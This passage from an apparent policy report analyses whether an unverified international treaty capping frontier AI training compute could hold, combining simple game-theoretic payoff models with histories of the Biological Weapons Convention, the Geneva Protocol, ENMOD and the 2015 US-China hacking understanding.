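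Economists call results of this kind folk theorems. As *Test-then-Punish* (2026) explains, sufficiently patient players in an endlessly repeated game can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure alone. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) derives a similar result for contracts, but assumes that reliable public monitoring reveals any violation after each round. The sample treaty has no such monitoring. Even with perfect monitoring, the theorem doesn't predict restraint, because two states that each expect the other to race will both race.

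### When a cheat keeps its lead

So far, we have assumed that a cheating state loses its whole advantage when the other side responds. That is plausible for tariffs, which a trading partner can match within weeks, but less so for AI, because a state that has trained a forbidden model still has it after its rival finds out and can use it to help develop the next one. To account for this, we can give the cheating state D instead of P in every period after discovery, which replaces P with D in both conditions.

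| Cheat's payoff per period after discovery | Longest tolerable lag | Lowest tolerable chance of discovery per period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no lasting lead) | 6 periods | 11% |
| 2 | 3 periods | 22% |
| 2.5 | 2 periods | 44% |
| 3 or more | None | None is enough |

When D is 3, a state that cheats is as well off after discovery as it was under the treaty, and it has gained something in the meantime. Patience no longer deters cheating, and neither does faster discovery, unless the other side can stop the training run before it produces anything useful. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a simpler model and suggests comparing AI agreements by how much each would raise the first defector's chance of winning the race.

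For the sample treaty, D probably matters more than the exact lag. By the time a rival discovered a hundred-day run on 29,000 chips, the model would probably already exist.

The advantage from cheating may also grow while a treaty is in force. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading AI power and a follower six months behind. Computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so a secret effort needs less time to catch up with the paused leader the later it starts. The follower would need 12 months if it started immediately, but only 5.7 if it started after two years. In month 18.9, the catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months, and the monitoring needed to deter cheating begins to cost more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it would make cooperation unsustainable from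 the start.

Gan describes these figures as illustrative, and they rest on assumed payoffs. But the mechanism would apply to the sample treaty, which limits training runs and lets parties accumulate unlimited chips. If a state's computing power doubled every six months and the work divided perfectly among its chips, after two years it could finish the hundred-day run in about six days.

### False alarms, other parties and companies

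The basic model assumes that nobody accuses an innocent party. If there is instead a 5 per cent chance in each period that one state wrongly concludes that the other has cheated, and so starts to race, restraint is worth less because it may end anyway. The chance of discovering real cheating then has to rise from 11 to 21 per cent to compensate. A more forgiving response, such as racing for a few periods and then returning to the treaty, would limit the damage from mistakes but would also reduce the penalty for cheating.

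More parties make this worse. In a treaty with twenty members, each has nineteen others to worry about. If each of those nineteen independently has a 2 per cent chance of cheating at a given time, the chance that at least one is cheating is roughly one in three. A member that started to race in response to a single cheater would also hurt the eighteen others that had done nothing wrong.

The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker. In practice, a company could cross the threshold without telling its government, which would then face retaliation for a violation it never chose. To prevent this, the government needs its own rules, inspectors and technical staff. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) makes the same point about treaties on sulphur dioxide. These formally bind states, but they aim to change the behaviour of power stations and drivers, and even a willing government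 may be unable to do that.

### Reasons to comply without inspectors

Some states would comply even if nobody could catch them cheating, because breaking the treaty isn't worth it to them. A government might lack the chips for a training run above 10^26 FLOP, or think the resulting AI too dangerous. In the payoff model, cheating (T) is then worth no more to that state than mutual compliance (R), so it has no temptation to cheat, however long detection would take. A treaty matters more to a state that would rather not race but would feel forced to if its rivals did, because that state mainly needs reason to believe its rivals are holding back.

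Domestic law and routine can also lead a government to comply. Chayes and Chayes point out that a treaty gives officials a rule, and that bureaucracies normally follow rules. Officials don't have time to reweigh the advantages and disadvantages of every commitment, and anyone who proposes an outright violation has to persuade colleagues who are used to complying. Under the sample treaty, companies would want to keep their licences and would have lawyers to tell them where the threshold lay.

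But rules that restrain a government may do little to reassure its rivals. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted space-based missile defences, while Congress insisted on a strict reading of the treaty that limited such defences. The Defense Department created a legal unit to check each proposed test against detailed internal rules. According to Chayes and Chayes, the unit applied the rules conscientiously, but the rules were classified and no Soviet lawyer had seen them. Chayes and Chayes also doubt that the United States would have accepted similar Soviet tests without being able to observe the features that made them legal.

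Concern for its reputation can lead a state to keep a promise without inspectors, provided that cheating would eventually come to light. Breaking a treaty can harm a state more than the same act would have without one. Chayes and Chayes argue that if the Soviet Union had built a forbidden missile defence, the United States would have gone well beyond matching the system and responded with hostility across the whole relationship. Dai cites evidence that the expectation of punishment helped the two countries keep some arms agreements that had no formal enforcement provisions. In the basic model, if lost trust reduces the cheat's payoff after discovery from 1 to 0, the tolerable lag before discovery rises from six periods to eight.

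People who work on a secret project may expose it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists spies, accidental leaks and whistleblowers among the ways to detect secret AI work. If 200 people know about a forbidden run, each needs only about a one-in-1,700 chance per period of exposing it for the combined chance to reach the required 11 per cent. This assumes that they act independently, which is optimistic because a government can select loyal staff, isolate them and threaten their families. The Soviet Union kept a much larger biological weapons programme hidden for years. The other side also has to believe the leak, and a government can dismiss a single defector as a liar.

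### Do states comply because treaties ask so little?

Treaty scholars have long disagreed about how much compliance these reasons can produce. Chayes and Chayes assume that states generally mean to comply. They think nobody could measure this, because there is no sensible way to count how often a state has kept its obligations. They attribute most apparent violations to vague wording, weak administrative capacity or the time it takes to change an economy. They consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful value, so they would rather clarify the rules, help states that struggle to comply and make states' conduct more visible.

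In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance is usually high but question what it proves. They imagine a school-board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent. She hears equally few mistakes in both and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, overlooking the possibility that the orchestras with less practice chose easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to make, and they may avoid those they would be tempted to break.

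The missing variable is depth, which Downs and colleagues define as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. In their model of a tariff agreement, both countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to support a cut of 5 per cent, but the deepest cut the model can support, about 37 per cent, requires the threat of permanent retaliation. A deeper agreement needs stronger enforcement because it gives each side more to gain by cheating.

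In their reading, American arms agreements since 1945 fit this pattern fairly well. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers but left room for more submarine missiles, and its successor, SALT II, allowed total nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s was more ambitious and was seriously violated. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about.

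The large cuts in missiles and conventional forces around the end of the Cold War are harder to explain. Downs and colleagues concede that these agreements look deep and had little enforcement, but suggest that the collapse of the Soviet system had already removed much of the motive to cheat. They may be right, but discounting a theory's main counterexamples this way makes the theory hard to test.

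The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Chayes and Chayes themselves say that states may refuse strict rules and settle for looser ones if they doubt that others will comply. For AI, this implies that a high rate of compliance with the Council of Europe's convention would be weak evidence about the prospects for a training ban. The sample treaty would be deep, at least for the United States and China, because it would forbid something that their companies are competing to do, and the evidence that states keep their promises is thinnest for deep treaties.

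### Would open societies comply while their rivals cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect a treaty to restrain only the United States and its allies. They argue that companies there would more or less comply because courts and regulators enforce treaty commitments, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They write that "Beijing intends to cheat", and add that China is behind in frontier models and chips, so it would gain from any agreement that slowed everyone else. They consider meaningful verification almost impossible because the same model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They propose instead that the United States and its allies deny China chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access, and develop AI as fast as they can.

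This argument is partly convincing. A secret American training run would have to get past company lawyers, congressional committees and a press that can publish leaks, and a Chinese one would face weaker versions of all three. In the model, the two states therefore have different detection lags, and restraint fails once either lag exceeds its limit. A treaty that relies on domestic law and leaks to expose cheating gives the more secretive party an advantage.

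The claim about Beijing's intentions is weaker. Dodge and Hochberg infer it from China's conduct in trade and from the record of other governments, chiefly Weimar and Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. China does regulate AI companies at home. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), it requires models to be registered and tested, so it has some of the means to enforce a limit, though it might not use them against a project the party wanted.

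Their main historical example is Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles. They note that other governments knew about the violations but lacked the political will to respond. Better inspection would not have helped much, because the threat of retaliation had failed. That threat is more credible in AI, where an American company could answer a Chinese violation with a larger training run that it already wanted to do.

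Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, give further reason to doubt that one side would keep complying after the other stopped. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that when one side violated the laws of war, the other almost always did too. Democratic institutions made some states slower to abandon their commitments, but Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". The finding is only partly reassuring for AI, because a state usually knows when an enemy has bombed one of its cities, but a secret training run leaves no victims to report it.

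The best reply to Dodge and Hochberg is therefore that their argument counts against treaties whose parties cannot detect cheating, and much less against arms control in general. Lamberth and Scharre note that the main Soviet-American missile treaties of the 1970s relied on each side's own intelligence gathering. For AI, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that no method can fully rule out a hidden facility with the computing power of 10,000 or even 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but that the larger one would be difficult to hide. The 29,000-chip run falls between these two sizes. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors inside laboratories and data centres could make unapproved runs extremely hard to conceal. Both papers suggest that detection is more feasible than "almost impossible".

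Denying China chips would also require detecting violations. Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe smuggling cases and Chinese buyers who sought access to restricted chips through cloud services, and a government that wants to stop this has to know where the chips are and who is using them. But their objection to the sample treaty is largely right. The treaty provides no way to find a violation, and the party that keeps its secrets better would have less to fear from breaking it.

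### Suspicion without a way to check or leave

The sample treaty could fail even if both governments would prefer to comply, because each would have to act on suspicion. Suppose American intelligence reports unusual activity at a Chinese data centre. The United States cannot demand an inspection, and it cannot prove the material breach that would let it lawfully suspend the treaty. It probably cannot withdraw either. Its remaining choices are to keep complying and hope that China is too, to break the treaty openly, or to start a secret programme of its own as a hedge.

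Adding one payoff to the basic model shows when hedging becomes attractive. This is the payoff to a state that shows restraint while its rival cheats, and 0 is a reasonable choice because that state falls behind. If any violation takes six periods to discover and the United States is sure that China is complying, a secret programme is worth slightly less than complying. But if the United States sees more than about a 21 per cent chance that China has just started to cheat, hedging is worth more. With a lag of three periods, that chance would have to exceed 77 per cent. Faster discovery therefore makes a government less tempted to cheat and less afraid to keep complying while it is unsure about its rival.

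A hedge can turn a false suspicion into a real violation. If Chinese intelligence noticed the American programme, it would have good evidence that the United States was cheating and no reason to believe that the programme was only a precaution. China could then start its own programme, which American analysts would take as confirmation of their original report.

A withdrawal clause would give the United States a lawful way out. Chayes and Chayes observe that a state using such a clause violates no legal obligation, although its exit may weaken the regime. The clause would help a government that was almost certain its rival was cheating but was reluctant to break the law. A credible threat to withdraw might also push China to explain what was happening at the data centre.

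On the model's payoffs alone, however, leaving is never better than hedging in secret. If China is already cheating, the United States gets 1 per period either way, though leaving brings less at first if it must comply during a notice period. If China is innocent, leaving openly starts a race at once, while a secret programme brings the cheat's payoff of 5 until China discovers it. At a suspicion of 50 per cent, hedging is worth about 19.4 in total, complying 17.7 and leaving immediately only 10. If breaking the law lowered its payoff enough to deter hedging, the United States would still comply rather than leave at this level of suspicion. Leaving beats complying only when the suspicion exceeds about 81 per cent. At 90 per cent, the United States would leave openly if breaking the law lowered its payoff by more than about 1.9.

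The clause would also make each party worry that the other might leave on three months' notice. Both would have reason to keep chips, data and staff ready for a large run, and such preparations are difficult to tell apart from cheating. An inspection would address that suspicion more directly. If inspectors cleared China, the United States could go on complying, and if they found a forbidden run, the United States could suspend the treaty for material breach without needing a withdrawal clause.

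## How did the Biological Weapons Convention fare without inspectors?

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since March 1975 but has never had inspectors. The Soviet Union, which had helped to draft it, was already violating it on the day it took effect, and Moscow didn't admit this for 17 years. Most other members seem to have complied, though many may never have wanted the weapons.

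### What the convention requires

Article I forbids parties to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. This rule is a general-purpose criterion, meaning that it bans items by their purpose instead of listing them. A culture of anthrax is therefore legal in a vaccine laboratory but illegal in a weapons plant. Parties had nine months to destroy any stocks or divert them to peaceful use. Other articles ban transfers and require each party to enforce the rules wherever it has jurisdiction or control.

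A party that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Neither route has settled a dispute. In 1996 Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft. *The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding) reports that the parties could not agree whether insects counted as biological weapons. In 2022 Russia complained to the council about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, while three members voted against and ten abstained.

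In 1986 the parties added annual declarations, in which governments describe their high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks, among other things. Nobody checks these declarations, and many governments don't send one. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* cites an official count of 113 submissions, 74 of them restricted. So only 39 of the 189 parties, about a fifth, let the public read theirs.

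### Why governments accepted a ban they could not check

Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in 1968, when joint talks on chemical and biological weapons were making little progress. Its diplomats conceded that verification in the usual sense was impossible. They suggested that the UN at least investigate alleged use, but the final text left this out.

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon unilaterally gave up American biological weapons. His advisers thought them slow, unpredictable and of little use to a country with nuclear weapons. They also worried that poorer states would learn from an American programme how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States had already decided to disarm, so it lost little by accepting a treaty without inspection. The Soviet Union, which had long resisted foreign inspectors, dropped its demand that the treaty also ban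 chemical weapons in 1971, and the two governments presented identical drafts that August.

The treaty was shallow for the United States, in Downs and colleagues' sense, because it required only what Nixon had already ordered. But it was deep for the Soviet Union, whose military had a biological weapons programme and wanted to keep it.

### How long the Soviet programme stayed hidden

In 1973, a year after signing the convention, the Soviet leadership approved a new network of laboratories and factories called Biopreparat. It posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise while its scientists worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other agents. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later estimated that it employed more than 30,000 people. Estimates for the whole programme, including military institutes, reach about 60,000. Other governments learned of the programme in stages.

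| Date | What outsiders learned | Time since the treaty took effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 1980 | The United States asks Moscow about an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk the previous April | 5 years |
| January 1984 | The Reagan administration formally accuses the Soviet Union of violating the convention | Almost 9 years |
| October 1989 | Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defects to Britain and describes the network | 14½ years |
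| January 1991 | American and British experts visit four Biopreparat sites | Almost 16 years |
| 1992 | President Boris Yeltsin admits the programme and orders its end; Alibek moves to the United States | 17 years |

The Sverdlovsk outbreak killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists disagreed about whether to believe them. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, interviewed Soviet doctors in the 1980s and found the explanation plausible. He changed his mind after leading a team to the city in 1992. The researchers traced where the victims had been on 2 April 1979 and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. Animals had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Local pathologists had also kept tissue samples, which showed that the victims had inhaled anthrax spores. Independent scientists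 took 14 to 15 years to publish proof, even though dozens of people had died in a large city.

In 1981 the United States also accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxin weapons for use in Laos and Cambodia, citing villagers' descriptions of a "yellow rain." That accusation has not held up. Meselson and other scientists found that the yellow spots consisted largely of pollen and were probably bee droppings. The convention had no inspectors who could tell other governments that the American accusation about Sverdlovsk, unlike this one, was sound.

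After Pasechnik's defection, the American and British governments pressed Moscow privately and secured the visits of January 1991. The Soviet hosts denied everything and hid what they could, but the visitors left convinced that they had seen a weapons programme. Alibek, who helped organise the concealment, had believed that the American renunciation of 1969 was a trick. He changed his mind only when he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991. The United States had disarmed, but for more than twenty years it had failed to convince the people working in the Soviet weapons programme.

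In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites. American and British teams went to civilian laboratories in Russia in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited sites in the West, including some owned by the drug company Pfizer. The process then broke down over access to military laboratories and had ended by about 1996. Russia has never opened its main military biological institutes to foreign inspectors, so outsiders cannot confirm that the whole programme ended.

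Public suspicion therefore came after about five years, and an insider's account after almost fifteen. In the payoff model, with one-year periods, cheating was worthwhile if it could stay hidden for more than six years. Leaks were also far rarer than the model required, which for a 200-person project was a yearly chance of one in 1,700 per person. Even if Biopreparat's staff before 1989 averaged only half of Alibek's figure, there was one revealing defection in more than 200,000 person-years, a rate over a hundred times lower. Admittedly, many employees knew only their own part of the work.

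Suspicion also did not lead to the retaliation assumed in the model. The United States could lawfully have withdrawn, but it still did not want biological weapons, so after 1984 it stayed in the convention and did not restart its own programme.

### Did the treaty make a difference?

Prior (2026) notes in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that only a few states, including Israel, Egypt and Syria, remain outside the convention. No government openly claims to have biological weapons. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the convention's meetings since 2006, calls this an underlying success. He argues that many commentators had expected the weapons to spread, and that the convention played a major part in preventing it.

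It is hard to say how much the convention contributed to disarmament. Britain ended its offensive programme in the 1950s and the United States in 1969, before the treaty existed. South Africa joined in 1975 but started a secret programme in 1981, which it closed as apartheid ended. Iraq signed in 1972 and built biological weapons in the 1980s before ratifying, then lost them through war and UN inspections. The Soviet programme ended when the state collapsed and the money ran out. Disarmament in each of these cases can be explained without the convention.

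Biological attacks may be rare more because the weapons are hard to use than because of any treaty. Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, even though that treaty has inspectors.

Still, the convention probably affected how the Soviet programme ended. It allowed the American and British governments to demand compliance with an existing promise instead of asking for a concession, and Yeltsin presented his decree of April 1992 as fulfilling international obligations. A treaty may therefore help a new government end a violation, even if it does little to keep a determined government from cheating.

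### Could inspectors have done better?

The revelations about the Soviet Union and Iraq revived interest in verification. Government experts studied 21 possible measures in 1992 and 1993, and negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995. By March 2001 the chairman had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required parties to declare relevant laboratories and factories, subjected these to a limited number of visits, and let a new organisation investigate suspected violations.

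In July 2001 President George W. Bush's administration rejected the draft and said amendments would not save it. American officials argued that visits would not catch a determined cheat but might expose defensive research and company secrets. Supporters of the protocol replied that the United States had itself asked for many of the limits that weakened the visits. Several delegations wanted to continue without the Americans, but the group worked by consensus, and according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), that rule halted the talks.

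The American objection had some force. Around the same time, Defense Department researchers bought commercial equipment and built a small germ plant in Nevada, partly to see whether it could be detected. They made a harmless relative of anthrax there, and the public learned of the project only when *The New York Times* reported it in September 2001. An inspector who visits only declared sites would never see such a plant. *Georgetown Security Studies Review* points out that weapons work at a declared site can look just like legitimate research, and that staff can clean up quickly.

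Seeing the research itself may not be enough to tell whether it is meant for weapons. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that it had blocked several apparent attempts to use its model Claude for research relevant to biological weapons, some involving variants of bird flu. Prior notes that the company acknowledged that a firm line was hard to draw, because the same research can help prevent disease.

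Iraq gives some idea of what inspectors can achieve. After the 1991 Gulf war, UN teams had far stronger powers than the protocol would have granted, yet they needed four years to get Iraq to admit that it had produced biological weapons. Their best evidence came from trade records, which showed that Iraq had imported much more growth medium for bacteria than its hospitals could have used. One of the weapons plants, Al Hakam, had supposedly been making animal feed. Four years is slow, but it took almost fifteen to get an inside account of Biopreparat.

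Bijl and colleagues suggest that inspectors stop trying to prove intent and instead rate each laboratory from Tier 1 (low risk) to Tier 4 on its use of dangerous agents, management, safety procedures and openness. A Tier 4 rating could lead to an investigation. This would make it possible to raise concerns without accusing a government of making weapons. But a well-run weapons laboratory could receive the best rating on management and safety and the worst on the other two indicators, for an average of 2.5, which is below Tier 3. The scheme would therefore be better at finding careless laboratories than secret ones, unless a very bad score on openness was enough to trigger an investigation.

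### The working group and the American AI proposal

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the parties created a working group to strengthen the convention. The group received 60 days of negotiating time over four years and, like its predecessor, works by consensus. By December 2025 the delegates had agreed on about half of a draft report. The share rose to roughly 75 per cent in February 2026 and to 93.5 per cent after the August session, counting text accepted only informally. These figures overstate the progress, because agreement on a paragraph lapses if the whole report fails. In August some delegations also refused to confirm wording they had accepted in informal talks.

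Even complete agreement on the draft would not produce inspectors, because it would only have the 2027 review conference set up another working group to discuss verification. Governments still disagree about whether all verification measures must be legally binding. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes an American attempt to confine the discussion to Articles I and II, which ban making and keeping the weapons. Many delegations resisted, some because they want verification to cover the convention's promises of technology for peaceful use.

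Export controls also remained contentious after the August session, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Iran and Russia had raised the most persistent objections to the package. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". According to CBW Events, individual delegates were already wondering whether a different forum would work better. Guthrie thought the Geneva Protocol was an obvious choice. The group's last scheduled session was due in Geneva on 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

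The United States had meanwhile changed its tone. On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged diplomats to use the political opening and worry less about the details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) points out that Mr Trump spent less than two minutes on the subject and offered little substance.

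On 15 December the Americans held an event on the proposal in Geneva, where Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, gave the main speech. CBW Events (2025) reported that many aspects were still unresolved. The same reporter's accounts of the working group's sessions in February and August 2026 describe the American delegation arguing about the scope and legal force of verification, but do not mention it presenting a design for the AI system.

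Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes a one-year voluntary trial in which software would compare the annual declarations with scientific papers, patents and purchasing records. If the software flagged a laboratory that had suddenly stopped publishing, for instance, a human analyst would decide whether to ask for an explanation. But the software would have the most data on the countries that publish most, and a secret programme would try to leave no public trace. The software could help governments decide what to ask, but they would still have no right to an answer.

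Governments still accuse each other of violating the convention. In a compliance report published in April 2025, the US State Department judged that Russia and North Korea had offensive biological programmes. Its findings on China were more cautious, and The Washington Times (2025) quotes an American official's concerns about Chinese research on toxins and drug-like agents with possible dual uses. In April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States and NATO of violating the convention through more than 300 laboratories worldwide. He gave no documented evidence, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026). The American findings carry more weight, given the Soviet record, but they rest largely on secret intelligence that other governments can't examine.

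### Is frontier AI easier or harder to limit?

The biggest difference between biological weapons and AI is military value, which makes AI much harder to limit. In an essay for CEPA, a think tank in Washington, James Lewis describes biological weapons as easy to create but hard to use, since they may infect the attacker. A government can give up such a weapon alone, as Nixon did, and stay calm when it suspects a rival of cheating. The United States and China expect large military and economic gains from AI, and neither has offered to stop alone. Secret cheating would also be more useful with AI. A hidden model can write software and speed up research from its first day, whereas a hidden stock of anthrax is useless until a war and cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it.

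An AI treaty would have fewer actors to control than the Biological Weapons Convention. Thousands of laboratories, in almost every country, could grow a dangerous pathogen, but only a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, can train frontier models. Lewis argues that every additional participant makes agreement harder, and that an AI agreement without China would have limited value. A treaty that started with two states would also avoid the consensus rule that has let individual governments hold up the talks in Geneva. The number of actors in AI will grow as chips improve and more companies can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

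Training facilities are easier to find than germ plants. The Nevada project needed one small building and ordinary equipment, while the hundred-day run on 29,000 chips would need a large data centre. From outside, though, forbidden training looks much like any other heavy use of the same chips. An inspector under the sample treaty would not have to judge anyone's intentions, because Article 1 limits the number of calculations, whatever their purpose. But that limit may soon be wrong. Lewis doubts that anyone yet understands AI well enough to set lasting performance thresholds, and the same doubt applies to a threshold for compute.

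Commercial secrecy helped defeat the 2001 protocol and would be a greater obstacle for AI. A visitor to a drug factory might learn something about how it makes a product, but one who copied a model's weights would have the product itself. The United States and China would also be letting experts from their main rival into some of their most valuable companies. However, AI inspectors would need to see less than biological inspectors do. To check a compute threshold, they would mainly need to know how many chips ran, for how long and on which job. Biological inspectors have to examine the strains, the equipment and the research itself, which drug companies want to hide.

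## What do other unverified agreements and comparative studies show?

Few governments badly wanted biological weapons, so the convention against them is only a partial guide to AI. Three other agreements without inspectors partly make up for this. The Geneva Protocol restricted a weapon that armies had already used on a large scale, ENMOD has no withdrawal clause, and a 2015 understanding between the United States and China concerned software. Researchers have also compared larger sets of treaties, though it is hard to separate a treaty's effect from the reasons states had for joining it.

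### The Geneva Protocol and the threat of retaliation

The Geneva Protocol, signed in 1925, bans only the use of gas and bacteriological weapons, but the League of Nations had discussed a wider ban in 1920. According to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2026), the League's military advisers thought that limiting production in peacetime would not stop armies from using gas in war. René Viviani, a French delegate, replied in effect that nobody could prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture, which would be even harder than preventing the manufacture of guns. Many of the chemicals also had commercial uses.

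The parties to the Geneva Protocol agreed "to be bound as between themselves", which made it a contract. According to Zanders, a state attacked with gas could therefore retaliate in kind, and the promise did not protect states outside the protocol, colonies or insurgents. Many governments, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, spelled this out in reservations, which are statements limiting what a state accepts in a treaty. NTI's *Geneva Protocol* concludes that the protocol therefore banned only first use. Most parties with reservations have since withdrawn them, because the two later weapons conventions forbid these weapons "under any circumstances". NTI's archived list still includes 23 countries with reservations, among them the United States, China, India and Israel.

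These reservations partly made up for the missing withdrawal clause. A state attacked with gas could respond without waiting out a notice period, and it remained bound to everyone else.

The protocol failed when the victim could not respond in kind. Italy and Ethiopia were both parties when Italian aircraft began dropping mustard gas on Ethiopian troops and civilians in December 1935. Ethiopia, which had no gas, complained to the League of Nations. The League had already imposed limited sanctions over the invasion, but they did not cover oil, and it lifted them in July 1936. Iraq, also a party, used gas against Iranian troops from 1983. UN experts confirmed this in 1984, but the Security Council never imposed a penalty, and the attacks continued until 1988. Zanders notes that the protocol did, however, give the UN a legal basis for the standing mechanism it set up in 1987 to investigate such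 allegations.

The main armies in Europe hardly used gas on the battlefield in the Second World War, though Germany murdered millions of people with it in camps. Both sides had large stocks, and in May 1942 Winston Churchill warned that Britain would gas German cities if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its experts wrongly believed that the Allies had them too. Many officers also disliked gas because it slowed their own troops and depended on the wind.

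Japan's conduct is the best evidence that the threat of retaliation mattered more than the legal promise. Japan had signed the protocol but not ratified it. It used gas repeatedly in China, which could not retaliate with gas, but almost never against American forces, which could. The United States had not ratified the protocol either, but it kept President Franklin Roosevelt's 1943 promise not to use gas first, whereas Italy was legally bound by the protocol and broke it.

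The protocol may still have helped. It gave governments a simple line between gas and no gas, and it gave officers who disliked the weapon a reason to leave it out of their plans. Historians cannot easily separate these effects from fear of retaliation.

The protocol let its parties keep the means of retaliation, but a state that obeyed the sample treaty would have no forbidden model ready when it discovered a rival's, and would need months to train one. The state could join with a reservation like the British one, but without inspectors it might not know when to invoke that reservation. The protocol is a better precedent for banning a particular military use of AI, provided that the victims could recognise that use.

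### Did ENMOD ban anything that states wanted?

ENMOD grew out of an American military programme that seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam from 1967 to 1972 to lengthen the rainy season and wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. The Defense Department could not say precisely how much rain this had added. After journalists and senators exposed the programme, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to negotiate limits and presented identical drafts of the treaty in 1975.

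The convention, in force since October 1978, covers only hostile uses with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects. The negotiators recorded that "widespread" meant several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" meant several months, or about a season. The convention therefore allows smaller, shorter effects unless they are severe. It also allows research and peaceful weather modification, so a party can develop the techniques as long as it does not use them against another party.

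No party is known to have violated ENMOD, and none appears to have used its complaint procedure. The parties have held only two review conferences, in 1984 and 1992. The convention came closest to being tested in 1991, when retreating Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells. Iraq had signed the convention but never ratified it. The convention also covers only the manipulation of natural processes, and lawyers disagreed about whether burning oil wells qualified.

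This clean record is weak evidence that the convention restrained anyone. The United States had renounced hostile climate modification in 1972, before the negotiations began, and no army has since shown that it can steer a storm or cause an earthquake. In 1996 a group of US Air Force officers wrote a paper imagining control of the weather over a battlefield by 2025, so some military interest remained. But the technology never became good enough for a government to want to use it, so ENMOD was shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense. The convention might matter more if the techniques improved, since the ban would already be in place. An AI treaty could be equally easy to keep if it set its compute threshold far above what any company planned to use for training.

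### The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking

In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies' competitive advantage. This was a political commitment without inspectors or an exit clause. The two governments also agreed to hold ministerial talks twice a year and to answer each other's requests for information about malicious activity.

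In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that break-ins by groups it believed were based in China had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. Its analysis covered 262 break-ins by 72 groups since early 2013. FireEye counted only break-ins it could detect, and it warned that the remaining attackers were more selective and more skilled, so part of the fall may reflect better concealment.

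The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the announcement, which makes it hard to credit the agreement. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies. Mr Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, which gave him reason to stop military hackers from working for private clients. In August 2015 American newspapers reported that Mr Obama was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that profited from stolen secrets. A senior Chinese official, Meng Jianzhu, flew to Washington shortly before the summit to negotiate. The threat of sanctions probably did much to produce the promise, which may well have strengthened a change that was already under way.

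Even the early compliance was incomplete. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported in October 2015 that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into American technology and drug companies, starting the day after the announcement. Both governments reaffirmed the understanding in October 2017, but in November 2018 Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond the agreed limits. The next month, American prosecutors charged two men with stealing data from more than 45 technology companies and said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations.

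A violation was hard to prove because whether hacking broke the promise depended on its purpose. Both governments remained free to spy for national security, so the theft of millions of US government personnel records, discovered earlier in 2015, would not have broken the promise. A hacker who copies the design of a jet engine may be working for an air force, an aircraft manufacturer or both.

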